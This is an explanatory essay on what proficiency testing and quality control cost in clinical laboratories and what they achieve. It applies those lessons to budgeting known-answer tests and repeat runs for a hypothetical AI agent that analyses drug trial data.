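An unannounced model change is harder to notice. The known-answer datasets in each batch may catch it, but the agent's log may show it sooner. For example, if the agent's code starts failing on the first attempt in 20% of runs instead of 5%, the log will show about 50 such failures a week instead of about 12, even if every AUC is still correct.

If the supplier retires a version mid-trial, the company can reanalyse all the earlier files with the new version, an option laboratories often lack. The trial then uses one method throughout, which is preferable under M10. The company should decide whether to do this before anyone compares the two sets of AUCs, so that nobody can choose the set they like better.

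### The classifier that moved to another site

A pipeline can also become unsuitable even if nobody changes the software. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari described a risk-rating tool that was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site but also used at a packaging site. Quality staff approved its proposals one at a time, and each seemed plausible. Reviewers noticed that the packaging site had no high-risk ratings only when they sorted several months of results by site. The client then began requiring a formal change and an assessment to use the tool at any site it had not been trained on.

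Reviewing single results was not enough, because an absence of high-risk ratings becomes suspicious only after many incidents. If one incident in ten is normally high-risk, the chance of seeing none in 29 is just under 5%, so reviewers at a site with 15 incidents a month would have reason for suspicion after about two months. If only one in 50 is high-risk, reaching the same 5% level takes 149 incidents, or about ten months. Submitting a known high-risk incident from the packaging site as a test could have revealed the fault on the first day.

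CLIA requires clinical laboratories to do this kind of check, with a system for noticing results that are inconsistent with information such as a patient's age, a patient's diagnosis or the usual distribution of results. Each month, the company could compare the agent's AUCs, refusals and excluded points by laboratory, dose route and trial.

A script can also prevent the simplest version of the problem by rejecting any file outside the agent's protocol, such as one from a third laboratory or from a trial in children, until someone has approved the change and tested the agent on such files.

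## What the testing costs and what it buys

When US regulators added 29 analytes to proficiency testing in 2022, CMS estimated that the changes would cost $26 million to $94 million in 2020 dollars, with an average of $695 to $2,511 for each of about 36,000 laboratories. These figures exclude the proficiency testing that laboratories already had to do.

### What additional proficiency tests cost

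A laboratory that offers one of the new tests has to buy and measure 15 samples a year, five in each of three events. CMS took the price of the samples from the 2020 catalogues of the eight approved programmes. It based the cost of measuring them on the fee Medicare pays for the same test on a patient. According to *Hidden Cost of Poor Quality in Laboratory Medicine*, Medicare paid $8.4 billion for about 380 million laboratory tests in 2024, or about $22 each. At that rate, measuring 15 samples costs about $330 a year, on top of the price of the samples. The average includes expensive genetic tests, so a routine blood test would cost less.

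Paperwork accounts for a large part of the estimate. CMS assumed that a manager in each laboratory would spend four to eight hours reading the rule and updating procedures, at $93.82 an hour. This one-time cost is $13.5 million to $27 million, about half of the low estimate.

The range is wide mainly because CMS did not know how many laboratories offered the new tests but were not yet buying proficiency samples for them. Its estimate for those laboratories alone runs from $7 million to $59 million. CMS left out the costs of meeting the stricter limits and of routine administration, such as ordering samples and keeping records. Several commenters thought the estimate was too low, but none supplied data when CMS asked for it.

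Cost also influenced the design of the scheme. Two events a year would have been cheaper than three, but CMS would then have needed at least 12 months instead of eight to identify an unsuccessful laboratory. CMS also rejected a stricter definition of peer groups, because programmes would have had to check the commutability of every new batch of test material on several kinds of instrument.

The burden is heaviest for small laboratories. Fifteen samples add 3% to the work of a laboratory that runs a test 500 times a year, but only 0.03% if it runs the test 50,000 times. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* notes that QC samples cause the same problem. It reports that a moving average of patients' results, which requires no extra samples, could replace one of the QC procedures for five of ten tests.

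### The overhead of an M10 batch

The M10 batch described earlier had 60 study samples. It also needed a blank, a zero sample, eight calibration standards and six QCs, which makes 16 extra samples, or 0.27 per study sample. The ISR repeats, 10% of the samples in a small study, need standards and controls of their own. If r is the share of samples that the laboratory repeats, and each batch has n study samples and k extra ones, then

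extra measurements per study sample = (1 + r) × (1 + k/n) − 1

| Study samples in a batch | Standards, controls and blanks | Extra per study sample | Extra with 10% repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 16 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

With small batches, a laboratory makes almost two measurements for every result it reports. Large batches are more efficient, but when one fails, the laboratory has to prepare 200 samples again instead of 20. If each quality-control sample has a 10% chance of failing, the laboratory rejects about 4% of its batches, which adds 0.05 measurements per study sample at a batch size of 60.

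The staff time needed to run a control can cost more than the control material. *How to Estimate the Cost of Point-of-Care CD4 Testing in Program Settings* (2012) looked at a small machine that South African clinics used to count CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Daily quality control cost $7.77, of which $7.33 paid for half an hour of a nurse's time. The control cartridge cost $41.60, but a clinic could use it for six months, so it added 43 cents a day.

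*Duplicate analysis method* (2015) reports that laboratories in India paid much more for CD4 controls, about $100 a month for each control level. It suggests measuring some of the previous day's samples again and describes this as adding no cost. However, it also puts the reagents at $5 to $6 per test, and a repeat uses reagents. Like ISR, this method cannot detect an error that affects both measurements.

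Independent measurement is also much more expensive than checking someone else's results on paper. The Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis medicines for many countries, paid for reviews of manufacturers' test certificates for 13,999 batches and for laboratory analyses of 1,388. *Quality assurance in anti-tuberculosis drug procurement by the Stop TB Partnership* attributes 29% of the quality control costs to the reviews and 64% to the analyses, so one analysis cost about 22 times as much as one review. The facility still kept its charge for quality control to 1.2% of the purchase price, and later 0.8%, by analysing only a sample of the batches.

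### Scores have risen

Federal proficiency testing became compulsory for most doctors' offices in 1994. That year, according to CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* (1996), hospital and independent laboratories, which had long been regulated, performed satisfactorily 97% of the time, compared with 89% for doctors' offices and 94% for other newly regulated sites. CDC thought the newcomers might lack laboratory expertise or experience with proficiency tests.

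Over the next ten years, the newcomers' results improved greatly. Edson (2005), in *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States*, compared failure rates among customers of the American Proficiency Institute, mainly doctors' offices, clinics and small hospitals:

| Test | Failed in 1994 | Failed in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Urine culture containing bacteria | 35% | 7.3% |
| Gonorrhoea culture containing the bacterium | 23% | 6% |
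| Cholesterol | 19% | 3.2% |
| Throat culture containing bacteria | 15% | under 3% |

Edson worked for the institute, which had an interest in showing its tests were useful, but the improvements are large and appear for every analyte he studied.

Results from other countries are mixed. In three Ethiopian hospital laboratories, the share of unacceptable results fell from 40.3% in 2020 to 20.6% in 2022 (*Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services*). In the Ugandan tuberculosis scheme, the median score rose from 88% in a laboratory's first round to 100% in its latest (*Implementation of GeneXpert MTB/Rif proficiency testing program*). But a Brazilian network that counts CD4 cells showed no steady improvement. In each of ten rounds from 2011 to 2015, 7% to 15% of its laboratories failed (*External quality assessment for CD4 + T-lymphocyte count test*).

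### Why scores can rise when testing does not improve

*Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) gives several reasons for falling failure rates. Laboratories may correct faults in their methods, buy more accurate instruments or train their staff better, which would also benefit patients. Other reasons might not benefit them. Organisers may improve the test material and the report forms, staff may become familiar with the programme, and the worst laboratories may drop out.

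Dropouts alone can make a scheme look successful. Suppose 80 laboratories each fail 2% of events and another 20 fail 20%, for an average of 5.6%. If half of the weak laboratories leave, the average falls to 4.0%, even though no laboratory has improved. The same problem affects *The Italian External Quality Assessment Program for Cystic Fibrosis Sweat Chloride Test*, which found a significant improvement in the 11 laboratories that took part continuously.

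GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, suspected in 2006 that something similar had happened in the United States. From 1999 to 2003, failures fell among laboratories inspected by state agencies and the accreditor COLA, mostly in doctors' offices, but many of these offices had switched to simple tests that are exempt from proficiency testing. Over the same period, the share of laboratories with repeated failures rose from 4.1% to 6.8% among those the College of American Pathologists inspected, and from 6.6% to 7.8% among those under another hospital accreditor. COLA replied in CLP's *COLA Says GAO Report Fails to Recognize Improvements in Laboratory Quality* that laboratories under regular oversight had improved. That does not explain the rise at hospital laboratories, which were also under regular oversight.

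Laboratories can also seem to improve by chance. In Wisconsin in 1994, 15% of doctors' laboratories failed the cholesterol test in the first event and 12% in the second, but only about 3% failed both. Ehrmeyer and Laessig (1995), in *Proficiency Testing 1995-2000*, concluded that most laboratories with a problem had corrected it by the second event. But about 9% of the laboratories passed the first event and then failed the second. If every failure had been due to chance, 0.15 × 0.12 = 1.8% would have failed both, not far below the actual 3%. Many of the laboratories that seemed to recover had probably been close to the limit both times.

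If laboratories mainly learned how to pass the tests, those with more experience of them should do better. *The Validity of Proficiency Testing* (Lawson, Tholen and colleagues, 1995) reports that in one College of American Pathologists programme, 7.4% of routine chemistry results were unacceptable in a laboratory's first year and 5.8% after more than four years. When the researchers separated the effects of experience and time, results improved over time in all four areas analysed. Experience made no significant difference in routine chemistry over the full period from 1987 to 1993, though it did in some other areas and periods. This is evidence against the view that familiarity explains most of the improvement, but proficiency testing may not deserve all the credit either, because better instruments could have helped every laboratory.

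The scores do contain information about a laboratory's routine work. Lawson and colleagues found that 5.1% of chemistry laboratories were in the lowest group three years in a row, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. For glucose, a laboratory's constant error in proficiency tests correlated at 0.79 with its constant error on internal QC samples.

An easy test provides little information about any laboratory except the worst performers. Just before the stricter CLIA limits took effect, the trade magazine MLO (2025) wrote that proficiency testing had become a formality for many laboratories, with no risk of failure.

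### The missing link to patients

In a review for CDC, Peterson and colleagues found no single study that clearly showed that proficiency testing reduces errors in patients' tests. Without such evidence, no one can say how much the testing improves patients' health. During the 2022 rulemaking, a commenter again objected that nobody had documented the benefit. CMS agreed that the value was hard to quantify and put no dollar figure on it, but it still expected more accurate tests and faster correction of problems.

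The question is hard to study because the testing is compulsory, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Peterson and colleagues recommend following the same laboratories for years and comparing their proficiency scores with their errors in routine work. This would at least separate real improvement from the effect of laboratories dropping out.

There is better evidence that a failed test can lead to a useful correction. Peterson and colleagues cite a College of American Pathologists study of laboratories with repeated unacceptable results. In half the investigations, laboratory directors found and corrected a technical problem, such as one with instruments or methods. They blamed the format or the test material in only 4.4% of cases.

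Other checks can find problems that proficiency tests miss. *Obtaining Valid Laboratory Data in Clinical Trials Conducted in Resource Diverse Settings* describes a trial of a microbicide, a product meant to prevent sexually transmitted infections, in which the organisers sent panels of test samples to the local laboratories. But they detected potentially major problems by retesting some real specimens and monitoring the laboratories' work. For the invented agent, this is a reason to spend part of the budget on repeating real analyses and reading the log.

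In APHL's *Proficiency Testing in the Clinical Laboratory* (2012), participants said the most important benefit of proficiency testing was greater confidence in the quality of a laboratory's work. That confidence is useful only to the extent that proficiency test results reflect routine performance, and in the blood lead experiment they were considerably better than routine results.

### A budget for the invented agent

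The agent analyses 12,000 datasets a year. Suppose each run costs $3, including the model and the computing, so the routine work costs $36,000 a year. Suppose also that a specialist costs $100 an hour, close to the rate CMS used for a laboratory manager. If the company added controls at M10's minimum rate of 5%, it would need 600 more runs a year, costing $1,800. With six known-answer datasets in every batch of 50, as in the plan described earlier, it would need 1,440 more runs, costing $4,320.

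The datasets cost far more than the runs. A specialist might need four hours to build a realistic file, calculate the target value with two independent programs and disguise the file as routine work. At $400 each, 200 such datasets cost $80,000, and the company can use each only once. A simulation script could produce the other 1,240, and a specialist would spend 15 minutes checking each file and its target value.

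The company also repeats 10% of its real analyses. If 1% of runs go wrong at random, about 14 known-answer datasets will fail in a year and about 24 repeats will disagree with the first result. The budget allows two hours to investigate each case.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on known-answer datasets | 1,440 at $3 | $4,320 |
| Repeats of real analyses | 1,200 at $3 | $3,600 |
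| Fully verified datasets | 200 at 4 hours | $80,000 |
| Scripted datasets | 1,240 at 15 minutes | $31,000 |
| Investigations | 38 at 2 hours | $7,600 |
| Total | | $126,520 |

Testing costs a total of about $10.50 per real dataset, three and a half times the cost of the agent's own work. Only 6% of the testing money is spent on runs.

Model changes would add to these costs. To rule out an error rate above 1% in a new model version, the company needs 299 error-free runs on new datasets. The runs cost $897, but 299 fully verified datasets cost $119,600. If a supplier replaces its model every six months, these checks could therefore cost more than all the routine testing.

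Each control sample in a laboratory uses instrument time and usually reagents, but the laboratory can often use the same control material for months, as the South African clinics did with their cartridge. Running the agent again, by contrast, takes few resources, but each test needs a new dataset.

### Changing the assumptions

| Change to the budget | Total per year | Per real dataset |
|---|---|---|
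| None | $126,520 | $10.54 |
| A run costs $0.30 | $119,392 | $9.95 |
| A run costs $30 | $197,800 | $16.48 |
| A verified dataset takes 1 hour | $66,520 | $5.54 |
| A verified dataset takes 8 hours | $206,520 | $17.21 |
| A specialist costs $200 an hour | $245,120 | $20.43 |
| All 1,440 datasets are fully verified | $591,520 | $49.29 |
| 40 companies share the 200 verified datasets | $48,520 | $4.04 |

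The price of a run is the assumption most likely to go out of date, but it has little effect on the total. If the price falls to a tenth of the assumed figure, the company saves less than 6%. If a run costs $30 because the agent needs a more expensive model or many more steps, testing costs more, but the routine work costs $360,000, so testing becomes a smaller share of the whole.

Reducing the specialists' hours would save much more. An AI model could draft the files, but a specialist would still have to check them, and the target values would have to come from programs the model did not write.

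If 40 companies shared the verified datasets, the price for each would fall from $80,000 to $2,000. They would all have to run the datasets at about the same time, before the answers could spread. They also could not share all of the work, because each company has its own file formats and way of wording requests. If adapting the datasets takes one of the four hours, each company pays $1,500 for the shared work and $20,000 for its own, a total of $21,500.

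An external round, in which participants know they are being tested, avoids most of the adaptation. Preparing three rounds a year of 22 datasets each would cost $26,400, or $660 for each of 40 companies, not counting the organiser's administrative costs.

### Compared with checking every result by hand

The company could instead pay a specialist to review all 12,000 results.

| Time per result | Cost per year |
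|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $100,000 |
| 15 minutes | $300,000 |
| 1 hour | $1,200,000 |

The testing budget equals about six minutes of review per result. That is probably too little time to find an error such as the missing tail, because the reviewer would have to look at the data and the agent's choices.

However, review can correct individual results, while known-answer tests mainly measure how often the agent goes wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the agent produces 120 wrong results a year. If a 15-minute review of each result catches 80% of them, the company corrects 96 results at a cost of $3,125 each. At an error rate of 5%, the same review corrects 480 results at $625 each. The company therefore needs to know the error rate to decide whether full review is worth the money, and it needs known-answer datasets to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

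A cheaper way to correct random errors is to run every dataset twice, for an extra $36,000, and have a specialist check only the datasets where the two runs disagree. At an error rate of 1%, there would be about 240 disagreements a year, and reviewing each for 15 minutes would cost $6,000. The second run would not reveal an error that the agent makes every time, but the known-answer datasets could. Together, the two approaches cost about $170,000, much less than a 15-minute review of every dataset.

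Testing is most valuable when a fault would otherwise last for months. Suppose an update makes a tenth of the results wrong and nobody notices for half a year. Rerunning 6,000 datasets costs $18,000, and an hour of a specialist's time on each of the 600 wrong results costs $60,000, for a total of $78,000. At its full budget, testing would have to prevent about three such faults every two years to pay for itself in avoided rework alone. With shared datasets, preventing one every 19 months would be enough. A wrong dose in a trial could cost far more than the rework, but that cost is hard to estimate.

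Testing to this standard makes less sense for a company with little work, because the number of runs needed to rule out a given error rate does not depend on how many datasets the agent handles. A company with 600 datasets a year would still pay $80,000 for 200 verified datasets, or $133 for each real one. A 15-minute review of every result would cost $15,000. The company would do better to review everything and join a shared round.
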